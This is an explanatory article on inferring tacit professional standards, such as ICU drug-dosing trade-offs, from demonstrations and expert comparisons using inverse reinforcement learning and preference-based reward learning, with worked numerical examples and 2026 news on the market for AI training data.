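# Recovering Tacit Professional Standards from Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning

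## What is a tacit professional standard, and why infer it from behaviour?

A tacit professional standard is a criterion of good work that practitioners apply and enforce but cannot fully put into words. For example, intensive-care doctors treat hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. A doctor asked what the drug is for will probably say that it raises the patient's blood pressure. But the doctor is also keeping the dose low, because the drug can itself cause shock, as Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez point out in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*. People describing their goals tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them, and few doctors would think to add that a better blood pressure reading is worthless if the patient then dies in the unit.

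Colleagues fill in the omission without noticing, so it does little harm between them, but it matters when someone tries to give the goal to a machine. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act so as to get the highest possible score under a scoring rule it is given. If that rule covers only blood pressure, the program will not try to keep the dose low. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a record of what skilled people did and infers the score they appear to have been pursuing. A related method, preference-based reward learning, starts from people's judgments of which of two or more outcomes is better.

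### Knowledge that people cannot state

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose starting point in *The Tacit Dimension* was that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the reasoning in an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), which begins with a cyclist who knows how to stay upright but cannot say how, and may even hold an entirely wrong theory of it. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and, in doing so, relies on many small muscular acts. Knowledge of those acts is tacit to the extent that the cyclist cannot say what they are. Polanyi argued that medical diagnosis has the same structure. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside.

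One set of experiments in that paper suggests why behaviour might be better evidence than testimony. Psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects' reactions soon showed that they anticipated the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, but when asked to identify those syllables, they picked the wrong ones.

Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge could be made partly explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and the tacit part shrinks as people turn their attention to the particulars. But such analysis is always incomplete, because a learner who has practised every fragment must still discover the knack of coordinating them. The traditional remedy is apprenticeship. Polanyi writes in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), in a passage quoted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, that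 the apprentice picks up the rules of the art, including some that the master does not explicitly know, by watching and emulating the master. IRL puts an algorithm in the apprentice's place, but tacit knowledge like the apprentice's is not enough. The algorithm has to produce a score that somebody can write down and, ideally, inspect.

The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but for social or practical reasons nobody has done so. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, depends on the individual's body and brain. Scientists might one day describe it, even if the cyclist never can. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society, and Collins saw no way to make it explicit.

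Collins's division helps in judging what a record of actions could contain. The unspoken limit on the vasopressor dose looks relational. A doctor who heard it stated would probably agree with it, and it should show up in hospital records as doses smaller than blood pressure alone would call for. Somatic knowledge leaves a trace only where someone or something captures the movement. A medication chart doesn't record how a doctor's fingers tap a patient's chest. When Matsushita (now Panasonic) was developing a home bread-making machine in 1985, the software developer Ikuko Tanaka apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. She noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it, a detail she would not have found in a recipe. The engineers needed a year of experiments to build the motion into a prototype.

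Collective knowledge is harder to find in a record. It is what a whole group would accept, so one practitioner's log is poor evidence of it. Any better evidence will be in patterns across many practitioners, especially in what they correct in each other's work. What the group accepts may also change after the recording stops.

### Habit, skill, guideline and standard

A record of people at work mixes several things that look alike. One way to tell them apart is to ask how colleagues would respond if someone departed from the usual pattern.

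A standard, as the term is used here, is what colleagues would enforce. They would object to a departure, correct it or think less of the person responsible, even if none of them could say exactly which rule the person had broken. Habits, skills and guidelines are different. A habit is a regular behaviour that nobody would defend. A doctor who always visits patients in order of bed number can reverse the order without drawing comment. A skill is the ability to do something, such as getting a needle into a difficult vein. Colleagues respond to its absence with training, and they don't think the person was aiming at the wrong thing. A guideline is a text whose wording people can check conduct against.

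Professional standards can differ from written guidelines. Several guidelines cover the treatment of hypotension, yet Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez report no widespread consensus on how to apply them. *Personal Knowledge*, in a passage reproduced in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), offers a general explanation. It describes rules of art as maxims, which help a person who can fit them into a practical knowledge of the art but cannot replace that knowledge. A doctor can therefore follow a guideline and still alarm colleagues, or depart from it with their approval.

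The enforcement test also has a computational version. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) used IRL to learn what clinicians prioritise in treating hypotension and sepsis. They then used the learned score to flag decisions where "most clinicians would agree that a better treatment choice was available". They inferred this agreement from treatment records, using the score in place of colleagues' verdicts. Even a correct inference would establish only what is customary in the profession, which is not always right.

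A researcher cannot tell which of the four they are looking at from how often an action occurs. Suppose that every doctor in a unit starts the drug at the same dose. They may be enforcing a standard, following a protocol, or accepting a default setting on the pump. The researcher learns more from seeing what the doctors do when the usual dose would be bad for a particular patient, and what happens to a doctor who gives it anyway.

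### One standard, different actions

A standard cannot be a list of typical actions, because it requires different actions in different cases. The mathematical framework behind IRL represents this by separating several concepts that people conflate in everyday language.

The *situation* (called the "state" in the technical literature) is what the decision-maker faces at a given moment, and the *action* is what they do in response. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of what happens next, given the situation and the action. The *reward function* assigns a numerical score to situations and actions, and an agent tries to maximize its total score over time. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A *demonstration* is a record of situations a professional faced and the actions they took. Most clinical demonstrations are ordinary hospital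 records that nobody made to teach a learner.

In an invented example, the reward function gives 10 points if a patient's blood pressure is in the safe range at the next reading and subtracts 1 point for each unit of drug. Three patients differ only in their dynamics, meaning how likely each dose is to bring the pressure into range.

| | No drug | 2 units | 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A: chance of safe pressure | 20% | 90% | 95% |
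| Patient A: expected score | 2.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Patient B: chance of safe pressure | 5% | 15% | 90% |
| Patient B: expected score | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Patient C: chance of safe pressure | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Patient C: expected score | 9.5 | 7.8 | 3.9 |

The best choice is 2 units for patient A, 6 for patient B and none for patient C, so a single standard produces three different actions. Without the penalty for the dose, the reward function contains only the goal the doctor mentioned, and the largest dose scores highest for all three patients, including patient C, who hardly needed treatment.

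The inverse problem is to work backwards from the doctor's choices to what the doctor cares about. An observer who knew the percentages and saw the doctor give 2 units, 6 units and none could conclude that the doctor was considering something besides blood pressure. But the observer could not tell how much the doctor minded giving the drug, because any penalty between 0.15 and about 1.4 points per unit leads to the same three choices.

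Real treatment takes many steps, so the formal version adds up rewards over time. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez write the dynamics as T(s′|s,a), the probability of moving to situation s′ after action a in situation s, and the reward as R(s,a). The best policy maximises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. Reinforcement learning searches for this policy given R, whereas IRL infers R from demonstrations of a policy it assumes is optimal or nearly so.

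Researchers have to decide what counts as a situation and what counts as an action. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez divided the hospital stays of 16,502 patients into half-hour steps. The situation at each step was a set of recent measurements, including blood pressure, heart rate and urine output, and the action was a dose of vasopressor and a volume of intravenous fluid. Bovenzi and colleagues used coarser categories, sorting patients' vital signs and laboratory values into 200 clusters and treating each cluster as one situation. For hypotension, they allowed four actions: no treatment, vasopressors, a single large dose of epinephrine, or the last two together. The analysis omits anything the clinician noticed but the researchers did not encode. According to *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an apparent mistake may only reflect such missing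 context.

### Copying the action or inferring the reason

Imitation learning is a more direct way to learn from experts. It trains a program to predict the expert's action in each situation and take that action itself, without inferring the action's purpose. An imitator trained only on patients like patient A would learn to give 2 units when the pressure is low. It would do the same for patient B, and the treatment would usually fail. A program that had recovered the reward function and had a model of how patient B responds to the drug could work out that patient B needs 6 units, even if no expert had ever demonstrated such a case. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez argue for IRL on the grounds that goals should carry over to new situations better than rules such as "if the pressure is too low, give a vasopressor".

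To apply an inferred standard to a new patient, the program needs the right reward, the right dynamics for that patient, and a correct assumption about how the expert's goals led to the expert's choices. Copying the expert requires none of these and can predict the expert's actions better. In Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's own experiments, a policy that copied clinicians matched their actions more often than the policies produced by IRL did. Success at predicting what experts do is weak evidence of knowing the standard they follow, and knowing the standard is weak evidence of being able to predict what they do.

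A recovered reward function is also useful because people can read it, at least if its designers have kept it simple. An expert can check it for goals that nobody remembered to specify, see how much weight each goal carries, and compare the result with what the profession says it values. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, wanted to know what clinicians are optimising for when they give vasopressors and whether their "true" goals match their stated ones, which copying their decisions would not reveal, however accurately it was done.

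Asking clinicians how they make decisions is simpler than inferring it from their behaviour, but Bovenzi and colleagues find that interviews and surveys, while they give valuable insights, miss the implicit parts of a decision. Yu, Liu and Zhao note in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (2019) that medical records usually contain no explicit information about the reward function either. Patient outcomes are also a poor guide to a doctor's judgment. Hospitals do not assign patients to doctors at random, so the doctor with the best judgment may have the worst outcomes because they treat the sickest patients.

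Still, researchers can combine asking with observing. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez interviewed intensive-care doctors before building their model and found that they think of a measurement in discrete terms, as acceptable or concerning. The researchers therefore designed a reward function that assigns a value to each combination of ranges. They used treatment records to infer where the ranges begin and what each combination is worth, which the doctors could not tell them.

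### The market for demonstrations in 2026

Employers have tried to record this kind of knowledge before. Sarah O'Connor, in The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), recalls the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who in the early twentieth century sent managers with stopwatches onto American factory floors to write down what workers had learnt "almost unconsciously". O'Connor argues that companies now face the same task with white-collar work. AI developers could train on the vast amounts of work that programmers had already put online, but most professions have nothing comparable. The investment firm Bridgewater, for example, found that general-purpose models picked out the news and documents relevant to its investment decisions only about half the time, and that better written instructions did not help. A smaller model that its own experts helped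 to train reached about 85 per cent.

An industry now supplies such expertise. The start-up Mercor sells training data to AI companies and pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Many of the people in this industry are white-collar professionals teaching AI models to do their own jobs.

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications, along with occasional snapshots of their screens. According to internal memos obtained by Reuters and described in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta wanted to improve its models where they struggle to use a computer as people do, for instance in choosing from dropdown menus. Staff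 could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the programme. In June Meta paused the recording because it had left sensitive data exposed, as Stan reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). The programme was still suspended in mid-September, and according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the recordings.

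Most of what Meta set out to collect was skill and habit. Choosing from a menu, for example, involves no standard that a colleague would enforce. As part of the plan, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also described a future in which AI agents do most of the work while employees direct and review it, and the agents "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". Those interventions come closer to revealing a standard, because each marks a point where a person found the work not good enough, though usually without giving a reason.

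Buyers of such records can be sure only that they are getting examples of what people did. Can anyone infer the standard behind those examples? If so, does the inferred standard still hold for a different patient, in a different hospital or firm, after circumstances change?

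## How does an algorithm turn demonstrations into a reward function?

Many reward functions can usually explain the same demonstrations. Four methods published between 2000 and 2017 have shaped how researchers choose among them, and each later method fixes a problem in an earlier one.

These methods are meant for tasks like driving. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they wrote in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that they did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. Such a function would have to assign exact weights to safe following distance, speed, lane changes and everything else a driver trades off.

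### The decision process

The setting is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Abbeel and Ng write as (S, A, T, γ, D, R). S and A are the sets of possible situations and actions, and D gives the probability of starting in each situation. T, γ and R are the dynamics, the discount factor and the reward function, as before. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action. If a patient's response to a drug depends on yesterday's dose, yesterday's dose has to be part of today's situation.

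The value of a policy, written V, is the total discounted reward that someone following it can expect from a given situation onwards. In IRL, the reward function R is not given, and the algorithm instead receives a set of trajectories, each a sequence of situations and actions. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines the task as finding the reward function that "best explains" the expert's behaviour. This definition doesn't specify what "best" means, and each method defines it differently.

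An invented example helps compare the answers. Its numbers are different from those in the example about patients A, B and C above. A doctor treats low blood pressure with either a low dose of a drug (1 unit) or a high dose (3 units). The hospital has records for two types of patient, and a third type is about to arrive.

| | Chance of safe pressure, low dose | Chance of safe pressure, high dose | Doctor's choices in 100 cases |
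|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 60% | 90% | 80 low, 20 high |
| Type B | 20% | 90% | 10 low, 90 high |
| Type C | 40% | 90% | no record |

Suppose the doctor's reward is w₁ × (chance that the pressure is in range) + w₂ × (dose). The chance and the dose are *features*, which are measured properties that the reward may depend on, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Inferring the reward function then means finding these two weights. The discount factor has no effect because there is only one decision per patient.

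### Making the expert's choice the best one

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out the result for a finite number of situations. Let R be a list of rewards, one for each situation. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from one situation to another when the expert acts, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. The value of the expert's policy is then (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. This is the total reward the expert can expect from each situation onwards.

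The expert's policy is optimal if nobody could gain by taking a different action once and then going back to it. In symbols, for every other action a and in every situation,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Each of these conditions is linear in R, so a computer can search the solutions quickly with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. But far too many reward functions satisfy the conditions. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every policy then earns the same reward and is therefore optimal.

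Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb for choosing one solution. Their algorithm selects the reward function that makes the expert's action beat the next best action by the widest margin, subject to a cap on the size of the rewards. It also subtracts a penalty for the total size of the rewards, which simplifies the function by pushing most of them to zero. For the more realistic case, where the researcher has only some trajectories and not the full policy, they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features and compared the expert with a growing list of alternative policies.

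These rules are reasonable, but real experts may not fit them. A doctor often faces two treatments that are almost equally good, and a rule that selects for wide margins will tend to exaggerate the difference between them.

Ng and Russell's assumption that the observed behaviour is optimal causes another problem with the dosing record. A perfect optimiser who gives some type A patients the low dose and others the high dose must rate the two doses equally for that type, so 0.6w₁ + w₂ = 0.9w₁ + 3w₂. The same reasoning for type B gives 0.2w₁ + w₂ = 0.9w₁ + 3w₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 0.4w₁ = 0, so w₁ and therefore w₂ must be zero. The only reward function of this form that fits the doctor's record is zero everywhere.

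### Matching what the expert achieves

Abbeel and Ng aimed to find a policy that performs as well as the expert's, instead of trying to recover the true reward function. Their method uses a policy's *feature expectations*, a vector μ containing the expected discounted total of each feature. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's value is w·μ, the sum of these totals multiplied by their weights. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. If their μ vectors are at most ε apart and the weight vector has length at most 1, their values differ by at most ε.

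So an algorithm can do well by the expert's standard without knowing what it is. The steps are:

1. Pick any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

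At the end, a person can look through the policies and pick a good one. Or the program can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always finishes. They also proved that, given (2k/(ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k/δ) demonstrations, where k is the number of features, it comes within ε of the expert's performance with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of situations does not appear in this formula because the algorithm needs only good estimates of k averages, whereas a program that copies the expert case by case needs demonstrations of every situation. In a test on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the algorithm approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than any of three copying methods. If the features are incomplete, the resulting loss in performance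 is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that they miss.

They then tested the algorithm on a simulated motorway, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The styles ranged from sensible to atrocious, including one that involved hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced the character of every style, although a person chose which of its policies to keep.

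The weights it learned for two of the styles show what IRL can add to a count of actions. In one style, the driver stayed off the road on the right and swerved back to hit cars in the right-hand lane. In another, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other traffic. Both demonstrations had a collision rate of 0.06, but the weight on collisions was 0.108 in the first, the largest of the six weights Abbeel and Ng list, and only 0.009 in the second, where the weight on the middle lane was 0.81. The weights thus distinguish a driver who was trying to hit cars from one who was indifferent to collisions. Abbeel and Ng say the weights generally make intuitive sense, but warn that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

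### The Stanford helicopter

The best-known early success with a skilled operator came from Abbeel, Ng and their colleagues at Stanford, who recorded an expert pilot's commands to a remote-controlled helicopter and the helicopter's movements. According to Arora and Doshi, the Stanford team used IRL to infer the pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used the resulting reward function to train a controller for the real helicopter. The controller flew advanced aerobatics, including flips, rolls and "funnels", in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its nose or tail pointing at the centre.

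Researchers can also use the expert's flights to estimate the dynamics, which here means how the helicopter responds to each command. A program that started by trying the controls at random would almost certainly crash the helicopter on its first flight, as The Gradient points out, and learning the dynamics from the expert's flights can avoid most of that risk.

The aerobatics are good evidence that the reward function was useful, but weaker evidence that the pilot weighed those 24 features in that way, since feature matching can produce excellent flying with the wrong weights. The researchers also had advantages that are rare in professional work. The laws of physics did not change between flights, and a bad reward function would have been obvious within seconds.

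### Allowing for inconsistent choices

Feature matching does not determine a single way to treat patients. Suppose that types A, B and C are equally common and that the doctor gives the low dose to 80 per cent of type A, 10 per cent of type B and 40 per cent of type C. A second doctor who gives it to 70, 0 and 60 per cent produces the same average chance of safe pressure and the same average dose, so no pair of weights can distinguish the two doctors.

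Inconsistent experts can also make step 2 fail. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that if the expert is not quite optimal, there may be no weights under which the expert's behavior scores higher than every alternative, and step 2 can then return weights of zero. Maximum margin planning reduces this problem by letting the expert score lower than some alternatives, with a penalty.

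Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, deals with both difficulties by assigning a probability to every trajectory. Many sets of probabilities would reproduce the expert's average features. The method picks the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, so that it assumes no preference the averages don't require. Solving this problem gives a simple formula:

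p(τ) ∝ exp(w·f(τ)),

where τ is a trajectory and f(τ) is its feature totals. The weights enter the calculation as the multipliers that enforce the match with the expert's averages. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one that is better by a single point is about 2.7 times as likely. Mistakes are possible under this choice model, but expensive ones are rare.

The algorithm finds the weights by maximising the probability of the recorded trajectories. It compares the expert's average features with those the current weights would produce, then raises the weight of any feature whose average is higher for the expert and lowers the others. It repeats this until the two sets of averages agree.

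With one decision per patient, the doctor chooses each dose with a probability proportional to exp(reward), and the weights can be worked out by hand. For type A, the low dose is four times as common as the high dose. The difference between their rewards must therefore be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39:

(0.6w₁ + w₂) − (0.9w₁ + 3w₂) = −0.3w₁ − 2w₂ = ln 4.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. Three of them fit the type A record perfectly but differ on everything else.

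| w₁ (safe pressure) | w₂ (each unit of drug) | Low dose, type A | Low dose, type B | Low dose, type C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| −4.62 | 0 | 80% | 96% | 91% |
| 8.96 | −2.04 | 80% | 10% | 40% |

The first row describes a doctor who dislikes giving the drug and does not care about blood pressure. In the second row, the doctor is trying to keep the pressure out of the safe range. Even a million more type A patients would not rule out either possibility.

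Type B patients do, because they face the doctor with a different trade-off. The doctor chooses the high dose nine times as often as the low one, so

(0.9w₁ + 3w₂) − (0.2w₁ + w₂) = 0.7w₁ + 2w₂ = ln 9.

Adding the two equations removes w₂ and leaves 0.4w₁ = ln 4 + ln 9 = ln 36 ≈ 3.58, so w₁ ≈ 8.96. Substituting this into either equation gives w₂ ≈ −2.04.

Dividing one weight by the other gives a standard that a doctor could discuss. Each unit of drug has to raise the chance of safe pressure by about 23 percentage points to be worth giving. The high dose is two units more than the low dose, so it has to raise that chance by about 45 points more. This standard explains why the doctor usually gives the low dose for type A, where the high dose adds only 30 points, and the high dose for type B, where it adds 70.

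Larger weights make the doctor more consistent, even when their ratio stays the same. Doubling both would leave the threshold at 45 points, but the doctor would give the low dose to 94 per cent of type A patients instead of 80.

Two weights can reproduce almost any pair of percentages, even those of a doctor who was considering entirely different features, so the close fit to types A and B is no evidence that the model is right. Type C provides the first real test. The high dose gains 50 points, slightly more than the threshold, and the formula gives a reward difference of 0.5w₁ + 2w₂ ≈ 0.41 in its favour. The doctor should therefore choose the low dose about 40 per cent of the time. If 75 of the hospital's next 100 type C patients received the low dose, at least one assumption would be wrong. The doctor might care about another feature, or might not choose in the way the formula assumes.

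The calculation above uses the expected reward of each dose, because the doctor chooses the dose but not whether it works. The 2008 formula instead applies to whole trajectories, including their outcomes. Gammelli and colleagues explain that the formula holds as written only when each action has one possible result, and that otherwise it must be multiplied by the probabilities of the chance events. Even then, it gives extra probability to trajectories that happened to end well, as if the doctor could choose whether the dose works.

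The doctor's odds of giving the low dose fall from 4:1 for type A to 1:9 for type B, a 36-fold change. If the feature is whether the pressure came into range, the whole-trajectory formula can produce at most a threefold change, whatever the weights. A later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids the problem by making each choice depend only on what the person could know at the time.

### Applying the weights to new cases

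Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient, argued that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi add that even a slight change in the dynamics can make a policy useless, and that there is no straightforward way to revise it. A reward function, they argue, may only need to be extended to cover new situations.

In the dosing example, suppose the high dose becomes less effective for type B patients, so their chance of safe pressure falls from 90 to 50 per cent. The high dose now gains only 30 points, the same as for type A, so the doctor should switch to the low dose in about 80 per cent of cases.

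The weights also apply to actions that nobody has demonstrated. If the hospital introduces a 2-unit dose that works for 80 per cent of type C patients, the formula predicts that the doctor will choose it about 65 per cent of the time.

Both predictions assume that the doctor's priorities stay the same after the change. Abbeel and Ng call the superiority of the reward function a "presupposition" on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests. The reasoning is sound for the true reward function, but an inferred one may reflect something particular to the place where the demonstrations came from.

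### Learning without a list of features

Maximum entropy IRL has to compare the expert's trajectories with every other possible trajectory, because their probabilities must add up to 1. This is easy with two doses but impractical for a robot with many joints, and it cannot be done directly if nobody knows the dynamics. Someone also has to choose the features in advance, which is awkward if the standard is tacit.

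In 2017 Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine proposed adversarial IRL, which trains two programs against each other. One is a policy that tries to behave like the expert. The other, called the discriminator, receives actions from both and estimates the probability that each came from the expert. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, give its formula:

D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π),

where r is the current estimate of the reward and π is the probability that the learning policy would have taken that action. Training improves r until the discriminator separates the two sources as well as it can. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy using r as its reward, and the cycle repeats until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart. A neural network can represent r, so nobody has to list the features. Nor does anyone have to write down the dynamics, because the policy meets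 them by acting. The cost is that it needs somewhere to act. A robot can practise in a simulator, but a hospital cannot let a half-trained policy experiment on patients.

An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also used a discriminator, but it was designed to reproduce behaviour and did not produce a reward function that researchers could use elsewhere. Fu and colleagues built the reward into the discriminator so that they could extract it afterwards.

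Suppose the learning policy begins by choosing between the two doses at random for type A patients. A low dose is then more likely to have come from the doctor than from the policy, and the best possible discriminator puts the probability at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 per cent. For the formula to give that answer, exp(r) must be 0.8 for the low dose, and by the same reasoning it must be 0.2 for the high dose. The difference between the two rewards is ln 4, as in the hand calculation.

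But this r is only the logarithm of how often the doctor chose each dose. It restates the doctor's habit as a score and is not based on blood pressure or the amount of drug, so it implies nothing in particular about type C. A network flexible enough to fit any behaviour can always produce a reward like this. To prevent that, Fu and colleagues made the reward depend only on the situation, not on the action, so that it would have to represent what the expert was trying to bring about.

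### Weights, networks and programs

A learned reward can take several forms. Ng and Russell's simplest algorithm produces a table with one number for each situation. A list of weights is shorter and easier to discuss, as with the 23 points per unit of drug, but it can only contain features that someone thought to measure. A neural network can learn its own features from images or long records, but it is very hard to interpret.

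A reward function written as a program can be more flexible than a list of weights and still be readable. Sapora and colleagues use a large language model to write one in Python. The model receives trajectories from an expert and from a policy that acts at random, and it drafts programs meant to score the expert's situations high and the others low. It then repeatedly revises the most successful drafts, using examples they scored wrongly. If necessary, the researchers train a policy on the best program and add its behaviour to the negative examples, which exposes loopholes in the program.

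GRACE was tested on BabyAI, a set of simple puzzles in which an agent moves through rooms to find objects and open doors. When one reward function had to cover many tasks, policies trained on it succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for policies trained on the true reward and 31 per cent for GAIL. GRACE had 8 expert trajectories for each task, whereas GAIL had 2,000. In simulated robot control the results were closer, and GAIL did better than GRACE on the most complex body, a humanoid.

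Inferring the reward function was easier in these experiments than inferring a doctor's standard would be. The BabyAI demonstrations came from a program that solves the puzzles optimally, and the researchers used only the last situation of each one as a positive example, which showed the language model what success looked like. Even so, in a task that required opening two doors in a particular order, GRACE often proposed a reward that did not depend on the order. In another, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping two balls without checking where they landed. Because every demonstration got these details right, none showed that they mattered. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant example of failure easily fixes such errors. In professional work, a colleague's correction could serve the same purpose.

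The main advantage of a program is that people can find its mistakes by reading it. One of the published programs scores attempts to set a timer on an Android phone, giving 0.2 points for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for entering the first digits correctly, and 100 for entering the right time. According to a comment in the code, entering the right time counts as success even if the timer has not started. If the instruction contains no time, the program defaults to one minute. A user who objects to either rule could change it by editing a line.

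However, even when code is readable, an engineer could follow every step of the calculation without learning what the expert was trying to do. In the program for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, for example, one line rewards negative values of "feature 0" and another rewards positive values of "feature 5". The comments justify both on the grounds that these values are typical of the expert.

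## What do experts' comparisons add to their demonstrations?

Competent people mostly do good work, so a record of their work contains little evidence about what would have made the work bad. That is why GRACE often failed to capture the order in which doors had to be opened. Preference-based reward learning can fill this gap with an expert's judgment of which of two pieces of work, or two courses of treatment, is better.

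### Recognising good work

Producing good work requires getting every step right, but comparing two results only requires noticing a difference between them. A surgeon whose hands have begun to shake can still tell good stitching from bad. Describing the difference is harder than noticing it. If Polanyi was right that skilled people attend to the whole and rely on particulars they cannot list, they may judge the whole correctly even when they explain their judgment badly.

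Comparisons are attractive for tacit standards because the expert doesn't have to perform the work or explain the verdict. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. They asked for comparisons instead of marks because they found that people answered much more consistently. Marking consistently is harder because people have to remember what each mark meant earlier.

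### From verdicts to numbers

Most of these methods use a choice model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two plans, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Suppose experts prefer plan A to plan B in 75 per cent of cases. The odds are 3 to 1, so the two rewards must differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. An even split would mean no difference, and 90 per cent would mean a difference of ln 9, or about 2.20. Adding 100 points to both rewards would not change these percentages, because they depend only on the difference.

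The model's predictions can turn out to be wrong. If the experts also prefer plan B to plan C in 75 per cent of cases, the score differences add up to 2.20, so the experts should prefer A to C 90 per cent of the time. If they split evenly between A and C instead, no set of scores would fit all three results.

Maximum entropy IRL used the same formula for the doctor's choice between two doses. The difference is that the options in a hospital record depend on which patients arrived, while a researcher collecting comparisons can ask about any two treatments, including ones that no competent doctor would give.

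### The training loop

Researchers had been learning from human rankings for years before 2017, but mostly in small problems. Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to video games and simulated robots with a loop of three processes that run at the same time:

1. A policy acts in the simulated environment, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the program currently predicts.
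2. The program selects pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared.
3. The program refits the reward function, a neural network, to all the answers so far.

The program trains several reward functions on different samples of the answers and has people compare the clips on which the functions' predictions differ most. It also allows for people answering at random 10 per cent of the time. Without that allowance, a single mistake on an obvious pair could badly distort the scores.

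Policies trained from 700 human comparisons nearly matched ones trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Most of the comparisons came from contractors who were not experts and spent three to five seconds on each. Results in seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, and in one game, Qbert, the policy never got past the first level. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, although nobody had demonstrated a backflip or written a reward function for one.

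Collecting comparisons throughout training matters as much as the comparisons themselves. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward function learned from the early clips captured only part of the goal, and nobody was judging the new behaviour to correct it. Developers of language models now use a version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has produced large collections of judgments of texts.

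### Preferences from discharge summaries

Comparing treatment records takes clinicians' time, so Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, looked for preferences in text that doctors had already written. They used 25,370 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital by patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Each patient had a discharge summary describing the illness, treatment and recovery.

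A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, used each summary to score the patient's course from 1 (death after a rapid, possibly avoidable collapse) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). It also rated how informative the summary was about sepsis treatment, from 0 to 1. The researchers then sampled pairs of patients and marked the one with the higher score as preferred.

No clinician compared two patients. The standard was also at least partly explicit, because the researchers' instructions to the model defined each score. For example, a patient who newly needed dialysis and still needed it at discharge would normally get a 3. The method still had to infer how much each treatment decision contributed to a good clinical course.

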